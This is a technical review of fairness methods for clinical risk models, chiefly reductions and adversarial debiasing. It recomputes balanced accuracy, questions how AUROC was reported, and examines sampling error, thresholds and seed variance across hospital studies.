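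The second Drexel paper, *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* (Wang and Yang, 2025), tested the same two methods on the same patients to promote a technique called FairGrad. It may not be an independent replication. The first paper describes a single 80/20 split with five random initializations, whereas the second describes five-fold cross-validation, in which every patient is tested once. Yet for addiction treatment, the two papers report identical results for the ordinary model and both two-attribute models, to four decimal places in every column. It is hard to see how both descriptions can be right.

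For sepsis, the ordinary model has the same sensitivity, specificity and gaps in both papers, and so does the reductions model, but their AUROCs differ between papers. The ordinary model's AUROC is 0.7467 in the first paper and 0.7425 in the second, and the reductions model's is 0.7052 and 0.7154. FairGrad and the first paper's own method also have the same sensitivity and specificity for sepsis, although they are different algorithms. The two papers are best treated as one experiment with some unexplained numbers.

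The two papers also describe the positive class in the addiction data differently. The first paper predicts failure to complete treatment, while the second describes successful completion as the positive class. Swapping the classes would not change the averaged gap or balanced accuracy, but it would change which patients count as missed cases.

### AUROC computed from yes-or-no decisions

Liu and colleagues state that their reductions model produced only yes-or-no predictions. As in Boston, its reported AUROC in Singapore, 0.664, equals its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its sensitivity (0.542) and specificity (0.785), or 0.6635 before rounding. The reported AUROC also equals balanced accuracy for the post-training method, the only other method in the study that produced only yes-or-no predictions. The remaining models, including the adversarial network, produced scores, and their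 reported AUROCs are ordinary ones.

At the threshold Liu and colleagues used in Boston, the ordinary model had a sensitivity of 0.715 and a specificity of 0.724, which give a balanced accuracy of 0.7195. If they had discarded its scores and kept only its decisions, its "AUROC" would therefore have fallen from 0.790 to 0.7195. That drop of 0.0705 accounts for most of the 0.084 loss reported for the reductions model. In Singapore, discarding the scores accounts for 0.071 of a 0.140 loss, or about half.

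Liu and colleagues write that reductions "heavily degraded the classification performance". At the thresholds they used, this is a fair description of the Singapore results but not the Boston ones. Losing a usable risk score is a disadvantage for a hospital that wants to rank patients or move the threshold later, but it isn't evidence that the decisions got worse.

The same pattern appears in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026), which applied exponentiated gradient reduction to XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on 12 fairness tasks. Two of the tasks concern readmission of diabetes patients to US hospitals, and the rest concern income, credit, reoffending, bar exams and photographs of celebrities. Ordinary XGBoost averaged an AUROC of 0.803 and an accuracy of 0.780. Across 33 combinations of fairness criterion and tolerance, the reductions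 models' AUROC ranged from 0.692 to 0.704, while their accuracy ranged from 0.776 to 0.779.

A tolerance of 0.90 should permit nearly any gap, but AUROC was still about 0.70 there. The constraint seems to have remained active at that setting, because the gap under demographic parity was 0.066, compared with 0.100 for ordinary XGBoost. Even so, if the method really damaged the model's ranking of patients, AUROC would be expected to fall as the fairness limit tightened, and it shows no such trend. Kenfack and colleagues attribute the drop to the randomized mixture, which gives up calibrated scores to satisfy the constraint. Their explanation is consistent with an AUROC calculated from votes or decisions.

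Wang and Yang's AUROCs are harder to interpret. For addiction treatment, the two-attribute reductions model has an AUROC of 0.8265 and a balanced accuracy of 0.7793. The two would be equal if the AUROC were calculated from the same yes-or-no decisions as the sensitivity and specificity. It may instead be calculated from each patient's share of votes, which AIF360 returns in place of a risk. When the mixture contains few classifiers, that share takes only a few distinct values, and the resulting ties would lower the AUROC somewhat.

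### Balanced accuracy on all four tasks

Balanced accuracy depends only on sensitivity and specificity, so it can be calculated the same way for every model. The table uses the models that targeted race and sex together. The sepsis figures come from the second Drexel paper.

| Task and model | Reported AUROC | Loss of AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Loss of balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boston admissions:** ordinary | 0.790 | | 0.7195 | |
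| Reductions | 0.706 | 0.084 | 0.7060 | 0.0135 |
| Adversarial | 0.743 | 0.047 | 0.6815 | 0.0380 |
| **Singapore admissions:** ordinary | 0.804 | | 0.7330 | |
| Reductions | 0.664 | 0.140 | 0.6635 | 0.0695 |
| Adversarial | 0.748 | 0.056 | 0.6850 | 0.0480 |
| **Addiction treatment:** ordinary | 0.8640 | | 0.8035 | |
| Reductions | 0.8265 | 0.0375 | 0.7793 | 0.0242 |
| Adversarial | 0.8615 | 0.0025 | 0.8022 | 0.0013 |
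| **Sepsis deaths:** ordinary | 0.7425 | | 0.6931 | |
| Reductions | 0.7154 | 0.0271 | 0.6689 | 0.0242 |
| Adversarial | 0.7385 | 0.0040 | 0.6830 | 0.0101 |

On balanced accuracy, the order reverses in Boston, where the adversarial network loses nearly three times as much as reductions. Reductions still loses more on the other three tasks, though in Singapore and for sepsis the gap is much smaller than it is on AUROC. In Singapore, reductions loses 0.084 more AUROC than the adversarial network but only 0.0215 more balanced accuracy.

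Most of the other methods in these papers lost less accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' study, removing race and sex, reweighing, FAIM and another penalty-based method all kept balanced accuracy within 0.003 of the ordinary model's, but the post-training method's balanced accuracy fell to about 0.60 in both hospitals. Wang and Yang's own methods lost between 0.004 and 0.012.

The two emergency models also make different kinds of mistakes. Per 1,000 visits, with the admission rates in the data, the errors would be:

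| | Boston: missed admissions | Boston: false alarms | Singapore: missed admissions | Singapore: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 135 | 145 | 107 | 155 |
| Reductions | 162 | 129 | 171 | 135 |
| Adversarial network | 141 | 179 | 114 | 203 |

Reductions misses more patients who need a bed, while the adversarial network mainly adds false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed admission much worse than a false alarm might prefer the adversarial network's errors, even in Boston, where the network's balanced accuracy is lower, though its fairness gap would still be five times as wide as that of reductions.

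The choice of accuracy measure also affects scores that combine accuracy and fairness. In their second paper, Wang and Yang rank the methods by the harmonic mean of AUROC, one minus the race gap and one minus the sex gap. Adversarial debiasing scores higher than reductions on both tasks, 0.9232 to 0.9176 for addiction treatment and 0.8703 to 0.8691 for sepsis. With balanced accuracy in place of AUROC, reductions scores higher on sepsis, 0.8453 to 0.8434. These differences are too small to decide which method a hospital should use.

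### Different base models

Balanced accuracy puts the outputs on the same scale, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. Liu and colleagues compared an adversarial neural network with an ordinary logistic regression. They give no results for the same network without its adversary, so the loss of 0.038 in Boston includes any difference between the two kinds of model. The network may have been poorly trained or badly suited to a table with about a dozen columns. The wider gap in Singapore is also hard to interpret, because the network's gap might have been even wider without the adversary.

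Kenfack and colleagues' experiments show how misleading this can be. Their model, FairTFM, is a tabular foundation model, a network trained on a large number of artificial tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. It learns fairness through gradient reversal. On the 12 tasks, its results with a mild and a strong adversary were:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Demographic parity gap |
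|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.100 |
| XGBoost with reductions, smallest gap | 0.777 | 0.695 | 0.062 |
| FairTFM, mild adversary | 0.752 | 0.803 | 0.049 |
| FairTFM, strong adversary | 0.708 | 0.737 | 0.011 |

The mild adversary left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, while reductions lowered AUROC by 0.108 and accuracy by 0.3 points. But the 2.8-point drop comes from comparing a small transformer with XGBoost. Kenfack and colleagues also trained the transformer without an adversary, on the same artificial data. On ten real tasks, it was about as accurate as the version with the mild adversary, which still had smaller gaps. Much of the 2.8-point drop therefore probably comes from the difference between the transformer and XGBoost. Liu and colleagues' study should have included the same control.

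Wang and Yang say they used logistic regression for every method, which would remove this problem. But their description of the settings isn't entirely reliable. In the first paper, they say they kept AIF360's "default number of prototypes", a setting that exists in a different fairness method but in neither of these two.

### Different thresholds and objectives

Liu and colleagues chose thresholds for the ordinary model and the adversarial network by maximizing Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This also maximizes balanced accuracy, so both models had thresholds tuned for the measure in the recomputed table. The reductions model had no adjustable threshold and, if it used the method's standard objective, minimized the plain error rate instead.

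These two aims are nearly the same in Boston, where 47% of visits end in admission, but not in Singapore, where 37% do. When fewer than half of patients have the outcome, minimizing plain error favors a higher threshold, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The Singapore reductions model fits this pattern, with a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 79%.

We can roughly estimate this effect by assuming that the ordinary model's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for admitted patients and one for the rest, far enough apart to give the model's AUROC. In Singapore, switching from the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy to the one with the lowest plain error would then lower the model's balanced accuracy by about 0.017, a quarter of the loss attributed to reductions there. In Boston, the same switch would lower it by only about 0.001.

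Scoring the models by plain accuracy biases the comparison the other way, toward reductions, because the other two models' thresholds weren't chosen to minimize plain error. By this measure, reductions appears to lose less accuracy than the adversarial network in both hospitals. In Singapore, accuracy is 73.8% for the ordinary model, 69.4% for reductions and 68.2% for the adversarial network. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold chosen to minimize plain error would raise the adversarial network to about 70.5%, slightly ahead of reductions again, so the order of the two methods in Singapore depends on a choice of threshold unrelated to fairness.

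Neither Drexel paper explains how its thresholds were chosen. The two-attribute reductions model for addiction treatment flags about 31% of patients, although only 14% are in the positive class. A classifier trained to minimize unweighted error would rarely flag so many, so Wang and Yang probably applied a lower threshold to the vote shares or gave the rarer class more weight. Either choice would affect the balanced accuracy, and a threshold applied after training could also weaken the fairness guarantee.

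### Untuned rivals

Wang and Yang ran both methods with default settings, and they acknowledge in their second paper that tuning might have improved the results. AIF360's default tolerance for reductions is 0.01, which requires nearly equal error rates. Adversarial debiasing has no such target, only a setting for the adversary's strength, and the default evidently enforces fairness much less strictly. The experiment therefore compares a strict fairness requirement with a mild one, and the strict one will probably reduce accuracy more.

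The two methods may have been trained to meet different fairness criteria. In their first paper, Wang and Yang say they gave reductions an equalized-odds constraint "for a fair comparison", but they describe adversarial debiasing as a way to reduce differences in statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. If that describes what they ran, adversarial debiasing was trained for demographic parity but evaluated on equalized odds, which could explain part of its modest effect on the equalized-odds gap.

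Many hospital teams would start with the default settings, so results from those settings have some value as evidence. However, these results can't show the best performance either method can reach.

### Comparing costs at the same gap

The fairest way to compare the methods using these figures is by how much accuracy each loses at the same fairness gap. Suppose a hospital used the reductions model for a randomly chosen share of its patients and the ordinary model for everyone else. The overall balanced accuracy would be a weighted average of the two models' balanced accuracies, and the fairness gap would be at most the weighted average of their gaps.

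For addiction treatment, using the reductions model for 47% of patients would reduce the race gap to the adversarial model's 0.0395 and the sex gap to about the adversarial model's level. This mixture would lose 0.011 of balanced accuracy, compared with 0.001 for the adversarial model, so the adversarial model has the better tradeoff here, at least for modest improvements in fairness. The gaps are noisy, but the reductions model's drop in specificity from 79.8% to 77.2% involves about 1,800 test patients and is unlikely to be pure chance.

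For sepsis, a mixture with a 51% share for reductions would perform about as well overall as the adversarial model. It would have the same race gap (0.0492) and a smaller sex gap (at most 0.032, compared with 0.0395), but it would lose slightly more balanced accuracy (0.012, compared with 0.010).

Comparing the methods on the emergency data doesn't require a mixture. In Boston, the reductions model has a smaller gap and higher balanced accuracy than the adversarial network. In Singapore, the ordinary model has a smaller gap and higher balanced accuracy than the adversarial network, so the network doesn't improve fairness, though it loses less balanced accuracy than the reductions model.

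Other methods are better than reductions for some targets. In Boston, removing race and sex halved the gap and lowered balanced accuracy by 0.0015, whereas a mixture of the ordinary and reductions models would lower it by about 0.008 to reach the same gap. In Singapore, FAIM reduced the gap from 0.299 to 0.234 and lowered balanced accuracy by 0.0005, compared with about 0.017 for a mixture. On these data, reductions is useful when a hospital wants a gap far smaller than the simpler methods can reach.

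### Other studies from 2025 and 2026

Most recent clinical studies test only one of the two methods. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* compares adversarial debiasing with four other techniques, including reweighing, but not with the reductions method. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* tests adversarial debiasing alongside one method that alters the data and one that alters the predictions. Wang and colleagues tested the reductions method, but not adversarial debiasing, in a study of treatment for opioid addiction.

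The label "reduction" can also be misleading. *Machine learning-based mortality prediction in critically ill patients with hypertension* describes reduction as a penalty added to the training loss. The study used Fairlearn's implementation for standard machine-learning models, but the researchers wrote a "custom reduction term" for deep networks. Such a penalty lacks the repeated retraining and the randomized mixture that define the reductions method, so the deep-learning results are weak evidence of how a neural network would perform with that method.

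## Adversarial debiasing in hospital cohorts

Studies of adversarial debiasing on hospital records usually compare a neural network trained against an adversary with a similar network trained without one. This avoids the main weakness of Liu and colleagues' comparison, in which the ordinary model was a logistic regression. The adversary usually lowered AUROC, by up to 0.08, but raised it in a few tests. At Stanford, where the training and test patients came from the same hospital, the adversary clearly brought the groups' scores closer together. At hospitals outside the training data, most improvements were too small to distinguish from chance.

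### Cardiovascular risk at Stanford

US doctors use the Pooled Cohort Equations to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and to decide whether to prescribe a statin. Earlier studies found that the equations overestimate risk for some groups and underestimate it for others. Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, built an alternative from the records of 250,509 Stanford patients aged 40 or over, of whom 3,388 (1.35%) had an event. Their model predicted whether an event would appear in the patient's later records, rather than within ten years. Those records covered at least one year and 2.89 years on average.

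The adversary received the model's score and the true outcome, as equalized odds requires. Because it saw the score and not the yes-or-no decision, complete success would have meant equal error rates at every threshold. Pfohl and colleagues trained separate models for race (six groups), sex and age (four bands), and tested them on a random tenth of the patients:

| Adversary's target | Race | Sex | Age |
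|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (ordinary model: 0.773) | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.694 |
| Brier score (ordinary model: 0.0143) | 0.0137 | 0.0138 | 0.0136 |
| Variation in false negative rates | 0.267 → 0.044 | 0.118 → 0.007 | 0.347 → 0.043 |
| Variation in false positive rates | 0.451 → 0.563 | 0.477 → 0.231 | 0.927 → 0.522 |
| Distance between scores, patients without an event | 0.91 → 0.11 points | 1.07 → 0.10 points | 2.77 → 0.16 points |
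| Distance between scores, patients with an event | 2.64 → 0.93 points | 1.44 → 0.26 points | 3.63 → 1.89 points |

The variation is the standard deviation of the groups' rates at a 7.5% threshold, divided by their mean. The distance, in percentage points of risk, is how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match another's.

All six distances fell, so the adversary made the scores more alike. The effect on error rates is less clear. False positive rates became more uneven across races, although Pfohl and colleagues describe both error rates as much less variable after training. They attribute the problem with race to the 30,300 patients whose race was unknown, only 0.5% of whom had an event, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% in the other groups. The adversary mainly moved this group's scores towards everyone else's, which left the other five groups' scores less closely aligned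 with each other.

The fall in the variation of false negative rates may mean little for care. The 7.5% threshold comes from guidelines for ten-year risk. At a constant rate of events, a 7.5% risk over 2.89 years corresponds to about 24% over ten years, so the test used a much stricter cutoff than the guidelines do, and the models probably missed most events in every group. The measure divides by the mean false negative rate, so any gap looks small when that mean is high. A model that missed 97% of women's events and 98% of men's would score 0.005, but it would score 0.2 if the measure used its true positive rates of 3% and 2%.

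The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, is also hard to interpret when events are this rare. If the test patients had the same 1.35% event rate as the whole cohort, predicting that risk for every patient would score about 0.0133, better than any of the four models. The lower scores that Pfohl and colleagues interpret as better calibration may only mean that the adversary pushed predictions towards the average.

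The losses of AUROC depend partly on how the researchers picked their models. They tried 100 settings for each model and, for the adversarial ones, kept the setting with the most similar score distributions among those with a validation AUROC above 0.7. This rule allows almost any loss down to that floor, which is where the age model ended up. A milder adversary might have reduced AUROC much less. With about 340 events in the test set, the 95% margin of error on each AUROC is roughly 0.03, which is about the size of the losses for race and sex but well below the loss for age. Debiasing for age was likely to reduce AUROC the most, since event rates rose from 0.6% in the youngest band to 4% in the oldest.

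AUROC fell in nine of the twelve groups. Pfohl later examined such losses on a larger scale in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020).

### COVID-19 screening in four English hospital groups

*An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* introduced the adversarial network that Liu and colleagues later used, and tested it at hospitals that had supplied no training data. The aim was to identify emergency patients with COVID-19 from routine blood tests and vital signs while they waited for a laboratory result. The Oxford researchers trained the network on 701 first-wave cases from their own hospitals, each matched by age to 20 patients from before the pandemic.

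The adversary received the predicted score and the true COVID-19 status and guessed the patient's ethnicity from seven categories, including "not stated". The predictor minimized

$$L = L_P + \frac{L_P}{L_A} - \alpha L_A.$$

The middle term is the researchers' addition, meant to steer the predictor in the right direction early in training. With $p$ and $a$ again standing for the gradients of the two losses, the gradient of $L$ is

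$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{L_A}\right)p - \left(\alpha + \frac{L_P}{L_A^2}\right)a,$$

so the term strengthens the adversary most while the predictor is still poor. The update has no projection, so it can still move in a direction that helps the adversary.

The researchers set each threshold to reach a sensitivity of 90% in validation. They then tested both networks on second-wave patients in Oxford and on patients in Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. The spread is the standard deviation of a rate across ethnic groups, and every group counts equally, whatever its size:

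| Test site | Patients | COVID-19 cases | Spread of TPR | Spread of FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 22,857 | 2,012 | 0.0387 → 0.0224 | 0.0574 → 0.0539 | 0.866 → 0.867 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 2,005 | 0.0490 → 0.0480 | 0.0361 → 0.0361 | 0.867 → 0.857 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 439 | 0.0985 → 0.0975 | 0.0510 → 0.0387 | 0.867 → 0.864 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 144 | 0.0964 → 0.0954 | 0.1039 → 0.0970 | 0.894 → 0.894 |

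Adding the adversary barely reduced AUROC. The spread of true positive rates fell by 42% in Oxford and by 1% to 2% everywhere else.

### Whether the changes exceed chance

The study gives no confidence intervals for the spreads, but the group sizes allow a rough check. About 2% of the Oxford test patients were South Asian, 1% Black and 0.7% of mixed ethnicity. If a model's underlying true positive rate were the same in every group, its measured spread in Oxford would still be between 0.03 and 0.06, depending on how the cases were divided among the groups. The ordinary network's spread of 0.0387 is within that range, so there is no good evidence that its true positive rates were unequal. The adversarial network's 0.0224 is a little below the range, but a few different decisions in the smallest groups could account for the decrease.

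In Birmingham and Bedfordshire, both networks show spreads of about 0.1, which chance alone could produce. Measuring one group's true positive rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 185 cases in that group, and Bedfordshire had 144 in total.

The falls of 0.001 are even smaller. One different decision in a small ethnic group would often change the spread by more than that. The falls may also be partly due to rounding. All 20 spreads in the study's two fairness tables are square roots of numbers with four decimal places (0.0490 is the root of 0.0024, and 0.0480 the root of 0.0023), which suggests that the researchers calculated them from rounded variances. If so, the improvement in Portsmouth is a change of one unit in the last digit of the rounded variance, and the true change could be almost zero.

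The researchers report a significance test, with p below 0.0001 at every site. The test compares the two networks' predicted probabilities, so it shows that the adversary changed the scores but doesn't test whether the new scores are fairer.

A second experiment used the hospital as the sensitive attribute. The researchers pooled all four hospital groups and held out a fifth of the patients. The spread of true positive rates across hospitals fell from 0.0200 to 0.0173, the spread of false positive rates fell from 0.0529 to 0.0480, and AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.902. The change in the spread of true positive rates is also equivalent to one unit in the last digit of the rounded variance.

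### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Later that year, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, used data from the same hospitals to test an alternative method, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Here the action was the prediction, and a correct prediction received a larger reward when the patient came from a rarer group. They excluded patients with unknown, mixed or "other" ethnicity and trained on Oxford data from both waves. They also added a second task, predicting how patients would leave intensive care, using data from eICU, a US database.

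| Test set | TPR spread: plain network | TPR spread: adversarial | TPR spread: reinforcement | FPR spread: plain network | FPR spread: adversarial | FPR spread: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| Birmingham | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.059 | <0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Intensive care (eICU) | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
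| Four hospital groups, across hospitals | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.040 |

The adversarial network had a smaller spread than the plain network in six of the ten comparisons, a larger one in three and the same in one. Its spread was smaller in four of the five comparisons of false positive rates but only two of the five comparisons of true positive rates, so the evidence is weaker for the rate that reflects missed cases. The near-perfect result in Bedfordshire must owe a lot to luck. If cases there followed the ethnic mix of patients, only about four were Black and nine South Asian, and one different decision would have moved either group's rate by more than ten percentage points.

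The adversary's effect on AUROC ranged from a loss of 0.010 in Portsmouth to a gain of 0.014 in the intensive-care task. Reinforcement learning usually gave smaller spreads but reduced performance more. In Portsmouth, its AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.875 for the plain network, and its specificity was 51%, compared with 63%. For every 1,000 uninfected patients, it produced about 120 more false alarms than the plain network, while the adversarial network produced 36 more.

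The choice of base model could matter more than either method. In Portsmouth, XGBoost had the highest AUROC (0.882) and a true-positive spread of 0.133, twice that of the plain network.

### Adding a hospital in Vietnam

In *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024) added the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City to the four English hospital groups and again used the hospital as the sensitive attribute. The differences between hospitals were much larger than in the group's previous test. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care and 75% had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% at the English sites. They made up 2.6% of the training data, so this was not a test at an unseen hospital.

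| | AUROC, all sites | AUROC, Vietnam | Spread of TPR | Spread of FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.866 | 0.723 | 0.075 | 0.246 |
| Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.757 | 0.074 | 0.227 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.858 | 0.781 | 0.056 | 0.204 |
| Plain network without respiratory rate | 0.839 | 0.694 | 0.052 | 0.196 |

The large spread of false positive rates comes almost entirely from Vietnam, where the plain network wrongly flagged 83% of uninfected patients, compared with 24% across all sites. Adversarial training lowered the Vietnamese rate to 77%. The test set had only about 90 uninfected Vietnamese patients, so this means five fewer were wrongly flagged. The adversarial network also missed about nine more infected Vietnamese patients than the plain network did.

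AUROC in Vietnam rose by 0.034, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Across the English sites it fell, from 0.853–0.901 with the plain network to 0.830–0.849 with the adversarial network. The gap between the countries therefore narrowed partly because AUROC fell in England.

Dropping respiratory rate from the inputs equalized the error rates more than the adversary did, but it also reduced accuracy more. The measurement differed sharply between the two countries, and the researchers suspect that busy staff in Vietnam counted breaths carefully only when a patient looked unwell. Respiratory rate was also the most informative feature, and without it AUROC fell at the Vietnamese hospital too. Neither approach corrects the measurement, and a single threshold works poorly when 5% of patients are infected at one site and 75% at another. The Oxford group had suggested site-specific thresholds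 in its earlier papers.

### What a test at another hospital adds

Testing on a random split, as at Stanford, shows whether the groups' error rates are similar among new patients from the same hospital. Adversarial training has the same limit, because it can hide the group only as it appears in the training records. At another hospital, the same group label may cover different people. South Asian patients were 2% of Oxford's pre-pandemic records and 13% of Birmingham's test patients. Laboratories also use different equipment and hospitals admit different patients, so a feature that no longer reveals ethnicity in Oxford may still do so in Birmingham.

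The Oxford results fit this account, since the one sizeable fall in the spread of true positive rates occurred at the hospital that supplied the training data. But they are equally compatible with a lucky result in Oxford and no real effect anywhere. The outside tests do show that a threshold can perform poorly when it is moved to another hospital. Sensitivity was set at 90% in validation but fell to between 84% and 87% at the four sites. Specificity ranged from about 63% in Portsmouth to 82% in Bedfordshire, so the false alarm rate varied far more between hospitals than between the ordinary and adversarial networks.

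Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, mainly studied whether fairness transfers, although they tested ways of rebalancing the training data rather than adversarial debiasing. One of these methods uses an adversary, but to make synthetic patients realistic, not to hide patients' groups. They trained models to predict which heart-failure patients would die in hospital, using 43,663 admissions in Boston or 23,566 at Stanford from 2016 to 2019, and tested all of them on 37,008 Stanford admissions from 2021 to 2024.

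Rebalancing did not consistently raise AUROC within racial and ethnic groups, whichever hospital the training data came from. For logistic regression trained in Boston, two of the methods raised some groups' true positive rates by up to 3 points at a 50% threshold. The gain disappeared when Kumar and Rose chose thresholds for accuracy. The Stanford test data contained 1,053 admissions of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients, but the Boston data contained only 45. About six of those Boston patients died, which is too few to learn a reliable pattern from, however the data are reweighted.

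Even at the same hospital, the ordinary models trained on earlier Stanford patients identified fewer than 5% of deaths among later patients, overall and in every group. Such a model has small gaps in true positive rate because every group's rate is close to zero. Fairness gaps from outside tests should therefore be reported with the rates themselves.

### Hospital studies from 2025 and 2026

The recent study *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* applies different techniques to two hospital cohorts. It reports AUROCs within 0.01 of the ordinary models', whether the target was calibration or missed cases. As with the Oxford adversary, a fairness method need not reduce AUROC much.

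Studies more often use adversarial debiasing itself as a baseline. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) compares it with other methods on three prediction tasks from health records. However, the paper averages the fairness measures over three sensitive attributes, which can hide a gap that widened for one of them. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* cautions that adversarial debiasing may not improve every fairness measure at once, which matches the mixed results for true and false positive rates in England. In a much smaller study, *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, the average improvement was less than its variation across random seeds.

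Small groups can remain a problem even in larger databases. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care at a Boston hospital, with 4,400 stays and 494 deaths in the test set. Dividing patients by ethnicity, sex and insurance gave 30 groups with a median of five deaths each, so changing the prediction for one patient who died could move a typical group's true positive rate by 20 percentage points. The model correctly predicted 17 of 18 deaths among Black women insured by Medicare, the US programme mainly for people over 65, and two of five among Black women in the "other" insurance category. The 95% interval for the second group's true positive rate runs from about 12% to 77%.

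## How stable adversarial debiasing is across repeated runs

Most published results for fairness methods in healthcare are favourable. Renso (2026), in *Bias mitigation in machine learning models trained on structured health data*, reviewed such studies and concluded that most methods narrow the differences between groups with minimal effect on accuracy. For adversarial debiasing, some of the favourable results come from one training run or from the best of many runs with different random seeds. (A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights, the order of the training patients and often the split between training and test patients.)

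### Two more cases out of nine

*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* uses a public dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes. The researchers trained a small network with a gradient reversal layer and an adversary that guessed each woman's age group, and compared it with a logistic regression. Their main test set had 154 women:

| Age group | With diabetes | Found by logistic regression | Found by adversarial model | Without diabetes | False alarms, logistic regression | False alarms, adversarial model |
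|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 | 9 | 56 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 to 50 | 29 | 19 | 19 | 40 | 9 | 12 |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Recall (the true positive rate) rose from 0.556 to 0.778 in the oldest group, where the adversarial model found two more of the nine cases. It found one fewer case in the youngest group. The gap between the highest and lowest recall therefore grew from 0.100 to 0.215, even though the group with the lowest initial recall gained the most. Overall, the adversarial model found one more case and raised two more false alarms, and its AUROC was 0.790, up from 0.785.

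The researchers then repeated the experiment with five seeds, each of which produced a new split and new models. The mean gap fell from 0.328 to 0.303, with standard deviations of 0.281 and 0.271. The gap narrowed with three seeds, widened with one and stayed the same with one. If the adversary had no effect and each of the four changes were equally likely to go either way, at least three would be improvements 31% of the time. The standard deviations somewhat overstate the uncertainty in the change, because an unusual split affects both models. The standard deviation of the seed-by-seed differences would be a better measure, but the researchers don't report it.

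In the main test set, the logistic regression had its lowest recall among women over 50, but its average recall across the five seeds was highest in that group, at 74%, compared with 57% for women aged 30 to 50 and 45% for those under 30. The adversarial model averaged 73%, 60% and 44% for the same groups, so the large gain for older women disappeared and the youngest women still had the lowest recall.

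A further problem with the main result, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they chose the adversary's weight of 0.2 from five values after looking at recall on the same 154 test patients. With the weight at zero, which turns off the adversary's influence, the network found 35 of 54 cases (recall 0.648), the same number as the final adversarial model. That model's one-case advantage over logistic regression could therefore come entirely from using a network. In the tuning results, the network found only 34 cases at the chosen weight, so the final model may come from a different training run.

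### Sampling error with 9, 100 and 1,000 cases

Suppose two groups have true positive rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, and the test set contains $n_A$ and $n_B$ patients with the outcome. The standard error of the measured difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}.$$

If the model finds 70% of cases in both groups, so that the real gap is zero, the formula gives:

| Cases in each group | Effect of one patient on a group's TPR | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin of error | Average size of the measured gap |
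|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.1 points | 21.6 points | ±42 points | 17 points |
| 100 | 1.0 point | 6.5 points | ±13 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 2.0 points | ±4 points | 1.6 points |

The figures for nine cases are rough, because the bell-curve approximation works poorly in such small groups. With nine cases in one group, the margin of error is still about 30 points even if the other group has 1,000. Measuring a gap to within 5 points takes about 650 cases in each group.

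The last column is above zero because the gap is reported without its sign, so random errors in either direction make it look larger. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that this happens with all the common summaries of group differences, including the highest rate minus the lowest. In the diabetes test set, a model with a true recall of 63% in every age group would show an average gap of about 0.21 by chance. The logistic regression's gap of 0.100 is smaller than that, and the adversarial model's gap of 0.215 is almost equal to it.

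Lum and colleagues correct the variance between groups by subtracting the average sampling variance, $p_g(1-p_g)/n_g$, and replacing any negative result with zero. For the logistic regression, the variance between the three recalls is 0.003 and the average sampling variance is 0.017. For the adversarial model, the figures are 0.012 and 0.014. The corrected estimate is zero for both, so this test set provides no evidence of an age gap before or after debiasing.

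A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the test patients to estimate uncertainty. This resampling adds a second layer of noise that also inflates the differences between groups, so a bootstrap doesn't solve the problem by itself. In simulations with 100 groups and no real differences, Lum and colleagues found that ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value. Intervals corrected for both layers of noise contained it more than 99% of the time.

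### Variation from the training itself

Retraining a model adds variation beyond the sampling error in one finished model's results, even when the training and test patients stay the same. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks 50 times per setting on census and photograph data. The averaged equalized-odds gap varied widely between runs, while overall performance stayed fairly stable. Three bias-mitigation methods, none of them adversarial, did not remove the variation.

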